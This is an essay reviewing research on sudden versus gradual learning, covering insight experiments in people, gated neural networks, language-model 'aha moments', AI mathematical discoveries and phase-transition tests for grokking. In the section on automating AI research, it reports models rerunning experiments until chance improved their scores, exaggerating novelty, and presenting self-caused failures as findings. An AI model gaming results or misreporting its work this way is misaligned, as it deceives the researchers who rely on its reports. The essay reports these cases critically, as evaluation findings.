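Psychologists were arguing about whether learning is sudden or gradual long before large neural networks existed. *Slow or sudden* traces the dispute to early studies of animals learning to tell two signals apart. Some researchers thought the animals learned by trial and error, and others thought they were testing hypotheses. The Gestalt psychologists' idea of restructuring belongs to the same dispute. If they were right, insight might need a different mechanism from the one behind slow practice.

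### Can people feel an insight coming?

*Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving* (Metcalfe and Wiebe, 1987) compared how students solved algebra problems and insight puzzles. Every 15 seconds, the students marked how close they felt to a solution on a line from "cold" to "hot". Their ratings rose gradually over the last minute of the algebra problems, but on the puzzles they hardly rose until the answer came. In an earlier experiment by Metcalfe, the ratings for 78% of the correct solutions rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale.

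The students also ranked problems they had not yet solved by how likely they thought they were to solve them. The rankings had a correlation of 0.40 with the results for algebra, but only 0.08 for the insight puzzles, which is close to guessing. The puzzles did differ in difficulty, since the whole group's success rate predicted individual results well, with a correlation of 0.77. The students also overestimated how many puzzles they would solve, expecting 59% and solving 34%.

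Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed defining insight by this pattern of flat warmth ratings followed by a jump. The difference in warmth was fairly weak in their own first experiment, and later work has not always found it.

Some psychologists infer from findings like these that insight has a separate mechanism. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks add evidence that insight involves processes people cannot put into words, and other researchers have linked it to different brain regions from those active in gradual learning. But flat ratings only show that people don't notice any progress. A gradual process they were unaware of would produce the same ratings. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the general algorithm similarly formed while the network's score on unseen pairs stayed flat.

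### What averages hide

Learning curves usually show the average of a group, which can make sudden learning look gradual. Suppose 100 learners each jump from 50% to 100% accuracy, at moments spread evenly over 500 trials. The average rises steadily, by 10 percentage points every 100 trials, although nobody learned gradually. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* makes this point about people learning to sort objects, who discover the rule at different times.

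Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) re-examined the records of individual animals in many conditioning experiments, in which an animal learns that a signal predicts something such as food. They found that learning usually happened in abrupt steps. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* reports the same for mice looking for water in a maze. Their average learning curve was smooth, but each mouse improved quickly at a different time, and at least half of them abruptly changed how they got to the water.

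Harris found that individual rats learning to approach a food dispenser often began to respond late, but their response rate then rose relatively gradually. A smooth growth curve fitted each rat's behaviour just as well as a more flexible curve, assuming that the rat responded only once the learned association had passed a threshold. So even a real jump in one animal's behaviour doesn't mean that the underlying learning was sudden.

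### A rule nobody announced

Löwe and colleagues, who proposed the three behavioural signs of insight described earlier, tested people and networks on the same task. On each trial, a person saw a cloud of moving dots, pressed one of two keys and found out whether the choice was right. At first, the right key depended only on the direction the dots moved, and their colour, orange or purple, was random. On the hardest trials, only 5% of the dots moved together, and people chose correctly about 60% of the time.

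After 400 trials, the colour began to match the right key every time. Nobody told the participants, who could carry on judging movement. Anyone who noticed could do well even on the hardest trials, because the colours were easy to see.

To find sudden switches, Löwe and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials and measured how steep it was at the midpoint. They counted a switch as sudden if its curve was steeper than any in a control group of 20 people, for whom colour never became useful. By this test, 49 of 99 people switched suddenly, often within a few trials, or 15 to 30 seconds.

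The test seems reasonable but imperfect. Of the 49 people, 39 later said they had used colour, as did 18 of the other 50, though those 18 may have picked it up more gradually. Nobody in the control group had a colour rule to learn, so that group shows how steep a curve can get by chance, but not how steep it would be if someone learned gradually but fairly quickly. The 99 people were also a selected group, because another 96 had not judged movement well enough to reach this stage.

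Löwe and colleagues then trained 99 small networks on the task and applied the same test:

| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Switched suddenly | 49 of 99 | 46 of 99 |
| Average delay after colour became useful | 130 trials | 175 trials |
| Accuracy on the hardest trials just before the switch | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on the hardest trials just after it | 83% | 86% |

The delays varied widely in both groups, so the networks showed all three signs.

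### A weight, a gate and a penalty

The network has one input for movement and one for colour. It multiplies each input by a weight and then by a second number, which Löwe and colleagues call a gate:

output = (movement gate × movement weight × movement input) + (colour gate × colour weight × colour input) + noise

A positive output means one key and a negative output the other. The right answer is +1 or −1, and the loss is

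½(output − right answer)² + 0.07 × (|movement gate| + |colour gate|)

The second term, known as L1 regularisation, penalises the size of the gates but not the weights. After every trial, gradient descent updates both weights and both gates with a constant learning rate of 0.6, and each update includes random noise with a typical size of 0.05. The network has no mechanism that searches for new strategies or changes the update rule when a switch begins. Apart from the penalty and the noise, each input has the same chain of two multiplied numbers as the toy network.

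While colour is still random, it agrees with the right answer only half the time, so the examples give the colour gate no consistent push. The penalty pulls the gate towards zero by 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.042 on every trial. The colour weight has no penalty, and its slope contains the gate as a factor. When the gate is near zero, the weight therefore gets almost no training signal, and noise causes almost all of its movement. The networks had 800 trials before colour became useful, and 800 random changes of 0.05 typically add up to a distance of about 1.4.

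By the time colour became useful, the colour weight averaged 1.2 in size in the networks that later switched suddenly and 0.4 in the others. The colour gates were close to zero in both groups, so this difference was not visible in the networks' answers.

Once colour predicts the answer, its input is about 0.22 in the right direction. If the output is still near zero, each trial pushes the colour gate open by about 0.6 × 0.22 × the colour weight. For a weight of 0.4, the push is 0.053, only slightly more than the penalty of 0.042, and noise can easily hide the difference. For a weight of 1.2, the push is 0.158, almost four times the penalty. As the gate opens, the updates to the weight also get larger, so the gate and the weight speed up each other's growth, like the weights in the toy network. In the networks that switched, the average size of the colour gate ended at 0.7, while the movement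 gate shrank from 0.5 to 0.2.

The equations also show that when the colour weight is below about 0.32 (the penalty of 0.07 divided by the input of 0.22), opening the gate a little raises the loss. Changing the weight alone has no effect while the gate is at zero. The network is therefore on a flat valley floor with no downhill way out. But noise can move the colour weight along the floor until it passes 0.32, where opening the gate starts to lower the loss. Unlike in Ersoy and Wiesner's experiment, the noise doesn't have to push the network uphill.

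Löwe and colleagues call the hidden colour weight "silent knowledge", which seems too generous for the period before colour became useful. Colour was random then and the weight grew through noise, so it was more of a head start and contained no information about which colour went with which key. Some hidden learning did follow. In the first five trials after colour became useful, the slopes for the colour gate were larger in the networks that would switch, before their behaviour had changed.

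### Changing the ingredients

Several experiments support this account. In one, Löwe and colleagues set the weights of 99 new networks to the average sizes found in the networks that had switched, and left the gates unchanged. This raised the share of networks that switched suddenly from 46.5% to 70.7%. A large colour weight therefore makes a switch more likely but does not guarantee one.

Without noise, no network switched. Noise in only the colour weight and gate produced many switches, while noise in the movement weight and gate had little effect. A stronger penalty made switches rarer and later, consistent with the calculation above, because the colour weight then has further to drift.

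The total noise a network had received did not differ between networks that switched and those that didn't, and Löwe and colleagues conclude that momentary fluctuations matter most. This seems to contradict the idea of a drifting weight, but averaging could have hidden the drift. A colour weight of −1.2 works as well as +1.2 if the gate is also negative, so useful drifts can go in either direction, and they would have cancelled out if the totals were averaged with their signs.

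The type of penalty also matters. A squared penalty (L2) pulls on a gate in proportion to the gate's size. When a gate is at 0.01, the pull is only 0.00042, a hundredth of the L1 penalty's, which is too weak to hold a small gate shut. Networks with the squared penalty still improved abruptly, but they did so at similar times and did not split into two groups. Networks with no penalty also lacked the variable delay and the split. Both kinds did better at the task overall than the insight-like networks because they started using colour sooner.

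Löwe and colleagues also built a larger network with a hidden layer of 48 ReLU units and a gate on every connection from the inputs. With an L1 penalty on the gates, 18 of 99 networks switched suddenly, again after widely varying delays. The effect can therefore also occur in a network with a hidden layer, although it was much less common there than in the two-input network without one.

### Could people still have a separate mechanism?

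The networks in the experiment learned by a gradual rule, yet they switched suddenly, after unpredictable delays and only in some cases, as people do. This behaviour alone therefore doesn't require a special insight mechanism, although it is commonly used to argue for one.

People may have a dedicated mechanism for insight even if the network doesn't, because different mechanisms can produce the same accuracy curve. Earlier computer models of insight include one that maintains several strategies and switches between them, and another with separate modules for explicit and implicit knowledge. Löwe and colleagues did not fit these models to the data from their 99 participants, so the main advantage of their model is that it is simpler.

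The close match between 49 people and 46 networks is also weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. Löwe and colleagues adjusted the movement inputs so that each network was about as accurate as one particular person before colour became useful, and chose the learning rate to match people's average speed. The number of switches also depended heavily on the noise. No networks switched without noise, and all 99 switched when it was somewhat above the level in the main experiment. With a slightly different noise level, the networks could have switched far more or far less often than people. The fact that a single setting produced suddenness, delay and selectivity together is stronger evidence.

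The model also didn't predict which people would switch. A network paired with someone who had switched suddenly was no more likely than other networks to do the same. Löwe and colleagues take this to mean that the networks differed because of noise rather than trial order or initial accuracy. Noise might explain the differences between people too, but so could curiosity, boredom or how closely someone was looking at the colours, and the model includes none of these.

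### Teaching exceptions to a rule

A harder test is whether people and networks respond the same way when the training changes. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, using drawings of bugs that differed in body pattern, antennae and wings. A rule based on one feature correctly sorted six of the eight bugs into "good" and "bad", and the other two were exceptions. Each of 207 people had 240 training trials, and each of 207 networks was trained on one person's exact sequence.

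Some people saw only rule-following bugs at first and then more and more exceptions. Others saw a constant mixture, or began with many exceptions that later disappeared. Everyone saw each bug equally often overall. The order had a large effect on how many learned both the rule and the exceptions:

| Order of training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions added gradually | 65% | 51% |
| Constant mixture | 44% | 41% |
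| Exceptions first, then withdrawn | 19% | 29% |

The three orders ranked the same way for people and networks, though the effect was smaller in networks. Rubruck and colleagues explain the effect with a process similar to the closed colour gate. A network that has learned to ignore a feature barely responds to it, so the slope for that feature is weak and the network has trouble learning that the feature matters. They suggest that adding exceptions gradually helps reverse this, and note that people also find it hard to return to a feature they have learned to ignore.

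Rubruck and colleagues also fitted their networks, choosing the learning rate, the noise and a rate of random answers (30%) to match people's average accuracy across all the training orders, so some resemblance was to be expected. But gradually adding exceptions improved the networks' accuracy on them in 34 of the 35 combinations of settings they tried, so at least this effect does not depend on careful tuning.

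The experiment provides little evidence about suddenness, because it identified strategies in blocks of 48 trials, and a learner could change gradually within a block. It also doesn't show that people use gradient descent. Rubruck and colleagues state that biological systems do not learn this way, though they have similar difficulties. *The New Associationism* is more open to treating AI as a provisional model of human learning, but it notes that AI systems need vastly more data than people and use learning rules with no known biological implementation.

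### Problem solving and the feeling of insight

Participants in the dots task already had a strategy that worked, so they weren't stuck on a problem, and most had no reason to look for another strategy. Löwe and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from ordinary insight puzzles and call their task a special case of insight. They compare the delay before participants switched strategies to being stuck, because people fail to see the better solution in both situations.

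Someone solving the gardener's puzzle may also get no feedback before thinking of the hill, whereas the network received the right answer after each of hundreds of trials, and that feedback drove every update. The experiment therefore shows how repeated correction can lead to a sudden switch, but not how a person finds a new solution by thinking.

The network's change of representation was also modest. Löwe and colleagues gave it movement and colour as separate inputs, so it only had to change how much each one counted, whereas the gardener has to think of a third dimension that the puzzle never mentions. If insight means representing a problem in a new way, shifting attention from one supplied feature to another is at best a simple example.

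The behavioural signs also don't measure what insight feels like. Löwe and colleagues say that present-day machines cannot have "Aha!" moments because they lack awareness of their own thinking, though the experiment doesn't test this. They also suggest that in people, gradual learning might cause a sudden change in behaviour, which then causes the feeling, the reverse of the order we usually assume. Their participants didn't answer questions about colour until after about 800 trials, so the answers can't show whether the feeling or the change in behaviour came first.

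## Can a model have an insight while its weights do not change?

A language model can find an answer without any correction along the way, like someone working on the gardener's puzzle. Developers usually stop updating its weights when training ends, so the limits on small training steps don't apply directly to what it does afterwards.

### Searching with fixed weights

A language model writes one token at a time and takes in everything it has written so far before it chooses the next. A failed attempt therefore becomes part of the input and changes what the model is likely to write next, even though the weights stay the same.

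*Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle in which the task is to make 90 from 2, 26 and 38, using each number once. A model might write 2 + 26 + 38 = 66, which is too small, then 2 × 38 + 26 = 102, which is too large, and then 2 × 26 + 38 = 90. It goes from failure to success within three lines while its weights stay the same.

To do this, the model must be able to propose candidates, compare them with the target and drop the ones that fail. Each ability is useful in many other tasks, so gradient descent can probably build them separately and gradually. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen combinations that lead to right answers. Once the procedure exists, successive attempts can differ by any amount. For example, two successive attempts at a proof can use unrelated methods, even though a small learning rate keeps successive weights close together.

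Training also doesn't have to make the right answer likely. A model that rarely succeeds can keep trying, as long as it can identify a right answer when it produces one. Checking answers therefore matters as much as generating them. If 1% of the model's attempts are right, and it accepts all of those but also 1% of the wrong ones, the first answer it accepts is about as likely to be wrong as right.

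A small change in the weights can make a much longer search possible. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. Real models can sometimes go back and fix a mistake, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they show how gradual training could fairly quickly let a model find answers it couldn't find before.

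### Seven levers and a door

Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured learning of this kind in *Grounding Before Generalizing*, using a virtual room with seven levers and a locked door. In each attempt, the player moves two levers in order and then tries the door. Three combinations open it, and the player has 30 attempts to find them all. The three combinations share the same first lever in some rooms and the same second lever in others.

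The models read a record of their earlier attempts and the results, so they could learn during the task only from that text. Xiang and colleagues compared them with 80 people from an earlier study:

| | Attempts to find the first solution | Further attempts to find the second |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.8 | 3.3 |

Claude sped up abruptly after its first success, as people did. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 improved more gradually, and so did DeepSeek-V3.2.

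The size of the speed-up suggests that people and Claude were using the structure of the problem. Seven levers give 42 ordered pairs. A player who learned only not to repeat the first solution would need 14 more attempts on average to find the second. A player who guessed that the other solutions share a lever with the first, in the same position, would have ten pairs left, two of which work, and would need 3.7 attempts on average. This calculation leaves out what players learn from seeing whether a lever moves.

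The gradual improvers did no worse overall. Gemini found all three solutions in every run, in 9 attempts on average, while only 65% of people found them all. The averages for people and Claude appear to cover only successful runs (52 of 80 people and 47 of 61 Claude runs). An average over many runs also can't show whether any single run contained a moment of realisation.

A second experiment found a clearer difference between people and models. Xiang and colleagues gave the models all three solutions from another room with the same structure but a different arrangement of levers. People who had already solved such a room were faster from the first solution in the new one, but no model was. Some models sped up after finding one solution in the new room, as if they needed an example there before they could use the old structure. However, the people had worked through the earlier room themselves,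 whereas the models only read its solutions. The experiment also tested only models from late 2025.

### When a model writes "wait"

The best-known claim of machine insight comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. It reported that during reinforcement learning, its R1 model began to interrupt its written reasoning with phrases such as "Wait", reconsider its approach and sometimes reach the right answer. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment".

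d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, whose definition requires a change of strategy that helps with a problem earlier checkpoints had failed, looked for such moments in over a million samples of working. They trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. Another model, GPT-4o, marked the places where the working changed strategy. It found a change in about 6.3% of the samples, and only 1.8% met the full definition.

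Changes of strategy usually went with lower accuracy:

| Model and task | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion weights), crosswords | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion weights), mathematics | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights), mathematics | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), mathematics | 45.7% | 28.2% |

Across all three tasks, the smallest model was right in 2.6% of samples with a change and 16.4% of those without. This gap is misleading because about 83% of the changes came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved, with or without a change. On crosswords, the model was right more often in samples with a change, but this difference could be due to chance once we account for differences between the clues.

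In mathematics, the gap is real but hard to interpret. Models may change strategy more often on hard problems, and comparing attempts at the same problem reduces the smallest model's gap from 18 percentage points to about 8. Even on the same problem, a model is more likely to reconsider when an attempt is already going badly, so the remaining gap doesn't show that reconsidering makes the model less likely to succeed.

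d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro got better evidence by forcing the models to reconsider. They ran each problem a second time with an added line telling the model to rethink it step by step. The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 answers changed from wrong to right, and 23,500 from right to wrong. Some of the gain may come simply from having another go at the problem, but reconsidering clearly doesn't have to hurt. On crosswords, it added less than half a percentage point.

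The word "wait" is also a poor sign of a new strategy. Yang and colleagues describe one replication in which a model reflected on its answers before any reinforcement learning, and another in which a model learned to correct itself without adopting R1's conversational tone. The method used by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro depends on explicit cues, so it would miss a model that changed its plan without one.

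Yang and colleagues also compared the internal representations of ordinary models with those of models trained to imitate R1, which began many sentences with words like "Hmm" and "Wait". In the ordinary models, the representations of easy and hard problems became more distinct from layer to layer. In the R1-like models, they were distinct at first and then became more alike. Yang and colleagues suggest that "aha moments" help because the model comes to treat hard problems as simpler. But the two groups of models differed in much of their training, so the comparison can't show whether the moments of reflection caused this difference. The changes also occur from one layer to the next, so they don't show a new representation forming at the moment the model writes "wait".

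### "LLMs can't jump"

All these puzzles have a clear goal and a way to recognise success. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that the most important scientific discoveries have neither. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he asks whether a language model with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented general relativity, and concludes that current models could not.

Zahavy separates three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds patterns in data, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something surprising. He thinks that AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction. He considers it plausible that a language model could derive general relativity from the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, but he thinks it could not come up with those assumptions.

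Data would not have helped much, because Newton's theory already fitted it almost perfectly. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to acceleration matches the pull of gravity on it. The one known anomaly was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. The unexplained drift was about 43 arcseconds per century, out of the roughly 540 million that Mercury travels in that time. A system trained to predict planetary positions would have had a loss close to zero and, Zahavy writes, "no gradient" towards a new theory of space and time. It might well have accounted for the drift by adding Vulcan instead.

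This is the missing-signal version of the argument against gradient descent, applied to science. According to Zahavy, Einstein managed without a signal by imagining physical experience. He pictured a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, and they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would under gravity. Einstein concluded that the two situations were physically equivalent and built his theory on that principle.

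Zahavy argues that language models handle words about falling without any experience of it. He proposes world models, networks that simulate an environment and let an AI act in it. In his view, the AI has to be able to cut a lift's cable and see what happens, not just watch a video of the lift. He makes this proposal for the physical sciences. He expects mathematics to need a jump too, but one grounded in abstract structures instead of physical sensation.

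The lack of a gradient is a strong objection to trying to discover relativity by training a network on planetary data until a new theory appears in its weights. It is a much weaker objection to a model that searches with fixed weights. Such a model needs to have learned, from training on other things, to notice conflicts between theories, propose ways to resolve them and work out the consequences, but it doesn't need a gradient that points towards relativity. Zahavy says that a conflict between theories motivated Einstein, since Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance and electromagnetism worked through fields. He accepts that an AI could find such a contradiction, but says that finding it is different from knowing how to fix it.

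The main question is whether a learned search can propose the right new principle without simulating physical experience. Zahavy relies mainly on Einstein's own description of how he thought, which is good evidence that a person can reach a new principle by simulating physical experience, but not that this is the only way.

### The 3-SAT algorithm

Mathematics offers a partial test. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to find out whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies them all. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ assignments to try. The exponential time hypothesis, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, was that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Refuting it required an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An exponent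 of n/log₂n, for example, would be enough. With 1,024 variables, that exponent is about 102 instead of 1,024.

OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic published its own the next day. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Anthropic also formalised the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

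The algorithms matter for what they prove, not for their speed. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The result does not seem to be a refinement of what the model had read. Many claims about which problems are too hard to solve quickly relied on the hypothesis, according to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026). A model that could only repeat the usual view would have defended the hypothesis. The paper's 92 references also range from satisfiability to tensor rank and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, which suggests that the solution combined ideas from distant fields.

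The search was not sudden, though, since Claude produced 14 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred long novels. Some systems also update their weights while they work on a single problem. Zahavy describes how they invent variations of the problem and train on them, a method that helped a DeepMind system reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anthropic's account of the 3-SAT result mentions the model's output but no training on the problem.

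Anthropic gives more detail about another search, in which a research version of Claude found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked it to make a serious attempt at an open hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner left the mathematics to Claude but made the decision to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands in total.

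These results show that a system trained by gradient descent can reach an answer far from the prevailing view without a human guiding it there. They don't directly contradict Zahavy, who already expected AI to do well at deduction, because the 3-SAT question was precisely stated and its answer needed no new axioms. But they weaken the idea that a discovery requires a gap between prediction and data. No measurement led the model to the algorithm. The model could reason about whether each idea worked, and a proof eventually settled the question.

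### Research without a proof checker

Models have done much worse when testing an idea is slow and noisy. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new training technique. They compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Each model could use 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Testing 650 ideas would leave less than five GPU-hours for each.

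Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's technique, apparently copied from earlier methods, achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for slower training. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and exaggerated how new their methods were. A search with an unreliable check would produce these results because it accepts ideas that only look successful.

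Newer models that had probably read the paper during training still failed to match its results, so carrying out a known idea was difficult, as well as coming up with one. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found a similar problem on tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI. Models suggested promising research directions but designed weak experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

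Epoch AI repeated the tests with newer models in November 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. In research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. The procedure behind the mathematical results depends on trying new ideas and continuing past first attempts, which suggests that models have learned to search persistently in some fields but not in others. The comparison is rough because the 3-SAT and zeta results came from unreleased models and were successes a company chose to publish, whereas Epoch also reported failures.

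Physics falls somewhere in between. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and OpenAI announced results in quantum physics alongside its 3-SAT algorithm. Such problems are usually about what follows from accepted laws, and a calculation can often settle them. Einstein had to replace an accepted law when almost every measurement agreed with it, and it was only years later that astronomers measured the bending of starlight that helped confirm his theory. Today's models can't be tested on the same discovery because their training data includes general relativity.

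## What evidence would tell a jump from fast gradual change?

A model that searches with fixed weights can switch to an unrelated idea from one attempt to the next. Training moves the weights in small steps, so a sharp training curve needs some other explanation. There are four main candidates:

- The sharpness is an artefact. The network improves steadily, but the score, the spacing of the checkpoints or the time axis makes the improvement look sudden.
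- The network speeds up as it leaves a saddle. The route was downhill all along, but very shallow at first.
- The network crosses a barrier. The loss has to rise before it can fall, so noise or a large step has to carry the weights over.
- The change is a phase transition in the physicist's sense. It gets sharper without limit as the system grows, and would be a true discontinuity or singularity in an infinitely large one.

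An artefact, a saddle and a barrier are alternative explanations of one network's learning curve. A phase transition concerns a series of larger and larger systems, so it can occur alongside a saddle or a barrier. In Barak and colleagues' simplified parity network, the loss falls throughout training, yet the share of training time spent near chance approaches 100% as the parity problem grows. Ersoy and Wiesner connect the barriers in their linear networks to phase transitions that occur as the penalty on large weights changes.

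### Eight tests

| Test | Artefact | Saddle | Barrier | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the weights at every update | Steady progress | Many small gains that speed up | Loss on all the data rises, then falls | No prediction for one run |
| Use a continuous score | Sharp rise disappears | Sharp rise remains | Sharp rise remains | Sharp rise remains |
| Plot against distance travelled, not time | Sharp rise may disappear | Plateau shrinks, unless noise makes the weights wander | Plateau remains, because the weights wander in the basin | No prediction for one run |
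| Measure the loss along paths from before to after | Some path never rises | Some path never rises | Every path rises | Either result |
| Add noise | Little effect | Wait often gets longer | Wait gets much shorter | Depends on whether there is a barrier |
| Transplant parts from after to before | Small gains | The right parts shorten or remove the plateau | Enough parts put the network past the barrier | No prediction for one run |
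| Train many seeds | One group of similar scores | Similar starting weights give similar waits | Waits vary widely and some are very short | Runs differ most near the threshold |
| Enlarge the system | No steady sharpening | Depends on the task and starting weights | Wait grows if the barrier does | Ever sharper change at a shared threshold |

The distance test can hide a jump caused by a real saddle as well as one that is an artefact. When the two-weight network starts with an output of 0.000001, reaching 10% of the target takes almost three-quarters of the steps needed to reach 90%, but only a third of the distance, because the weights barely move on the plateau. BERT's jump survived a version of this test, which counts against the simplest saddle explanation as well as against an artefact. But batch noise keeps the weights of real networks moving during a plateau, which adds to the distance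 covered there.

To show that no barrier separates two sets of weights, it is enough to find one path between them along which the loss never rises. Proving that there is a barrier is much harder, because a rise along one path leaves all the others untested. Measuring the loss only along the straight line between them is therefore a poor test.

Repeating training with many random seeds can help distinguish a saddle from a barrier, because noise should sometimes carry a run over a barrier early. If the average wait is 5,500 epochs, as in Ersoy and Wiesner's trapped network, about one run in ten should escape within the first 580. None of Barak and colleagues' parity runs succeeded early, which fits a saddle better.

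### Where the results conflict

Researchers have tested language models using continuous scores, many random seeds and transplants. Experiments that follow every update or remove batch noise come mainly from small networks. Researchers also rarely run several of these tests on the same jump, so conflicting results may come from differences between the networks.

The results on noise are the most contradictory. Noise lengthened the wait in Sahasrabudhe's lookup task and shortened it for Ersoy and Wiesner's trapped networks. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested its effect on grokking. A one-layer transformer was trained to compute x² + y modulo 67, using all the training examples at every step, so there was no batch noise. The network still generalised, after about 3,000 steps.

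So this network did not need batch noise to carry it over a barrier, but disturbing the weights did help. In one set of runs, Chan and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pairs of weights within a layer whenever the network's path became too straight. This cut the wait before the network generalised to about 650 steps. Adding large random changes to the weights also made the network generalise sooner than it did with plain Adam. The results don't rule out every barrier, because the learning rate of 0.01 is high for Adam and long steps might have carried the weights over one.

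Transplant experiments also gave conflicting results. Fully trained attention immediately helped the Pythia models but not the grid-filling network, perhaps because that network received it much earlier in its plateau.

A single test is weak evidence. Zhao proposes that researchers who claim a new internal mechanism has formed should find a feature or circuit that predicts the ability, show that removing it destroys the ability and restoring it brings the ability back, and build a mathematical model that predicts the threshold.

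### Why a phase transition needs more than one size

Hong and Hong reported phase transitions in a single language model with 3.6 million weights, but results from one network can't show whether a change gets sharper with size. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) give a formula that shows why size matters. In a large system, the probability of a state is roughly proportional to e^(−dS), where d is the system's size and S is a number that depends on the state, so the same difference in S between two states has a larger effect on their relative probability as d grows.

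If two states have values of S that differ by 0.01, a system of size 100 is only 2.7 times as likely to be in the lower one, so it spends plenty of time in both. At a size of 10,000, the factor is about 10⁴³. If a small change in conditions reverses which state has the lower S, the probabilities shift gradually in a small system but switch almost completely in a huge one.

Physicists use finite-size scaling to tell a jump from fast gradual change. They repeat an experiment at several sizes and check whether the change gets sharper in a consistent way as the size increases. In the usual formula, which Zhao also proposes for sudden abilities, the width of the change is proportional to s^(−1/ν), where s is the size and ν (nu) is a constant. If ν is 1, doubling the size halves the width.

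### The strictest test so far

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to addition modulo a prime number p. They used p as the system's size, rather than the network's width or depth, because a larger prime gives the network more numbers to tell apart without changing the network or the training method.

The control variable was the share of all possible pairs used for training. The main experiment used a two-block transformer, 13 primes from 53 to 251, and 10 shares, with 50 seeds per combination, for a total of 6,500 runs. A follow-up used six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 shares between 36% and 46%, again with 50 seeds per combination.

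They also needed an order parameter, which is a number that distinguishes the two states, as density distinguishes water from steam. Accuracy describes only the network's answers, so they measured its internal representations of pairs it had not trained on. These are lists of 128 numbers, and the order parameter compares how much of their variation lies along the five strongest directions with how much lies along all the rest:

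m = log(share in the top five directions ÷ share in the rest)

If the top five hold half the variation, m is 0; if they hold 90%, it is 2.2; and if they hold 99%, it is 4.6. A high value means the network represents the pairs in a simple, organised way. Calculating m does not require knowing the finished algorithm, unlike the progress measures that Nanda and colleagues derived from five frequencies. Bi and colleagues averaged m over the last 1,000 or so steps of each run.

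The first diagnostic was a plot of m against the share of training data. As p grew, m rose more steeply from low to high values, and the rise stayed near the same share. Steepening alone is weak evidence of a jump, because a smooth change can also get steeper for a while and then stop getting steeper.

The second diagnostic, the Binder cumulant, describes how the 50 final values are spread:

U = 1 − (average of m⁴) ÷ (3 × (average of m²)²)

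U is 2/3 if all the runs end with the same m, 1/3 if half end at zero and half at some higher value, and about −2.3 if only one in ten ends at the higher value and the rest at zero. At a true threshold, the spread of m should have the same shape at every size, so the curves of U for different primes should cross at one point.

The curves crossed near a share of 0.390 in the main experiment, with the crossings spread over 0.057, and near 0.418 in the follow-up, with a spread of 0.019. Neither set of crossings drifted significantly as p grew. The two estimates differ by more than the smaller spread, but the main experiment's estimate is rough because it tested no shares between 0.35 and 0.40 or between 0.40 and 0.50. Bi and colleagues also had to choose which group of crossings to count, because some pairs of curves crossed more than once.

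The crossing test also works with other control variables. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) varied the step size and found that the curves for different matrix sizes crossed at a single critical value. Here, theorists can also calculate the critical value for infinitely large matrices and check the simulation against it.

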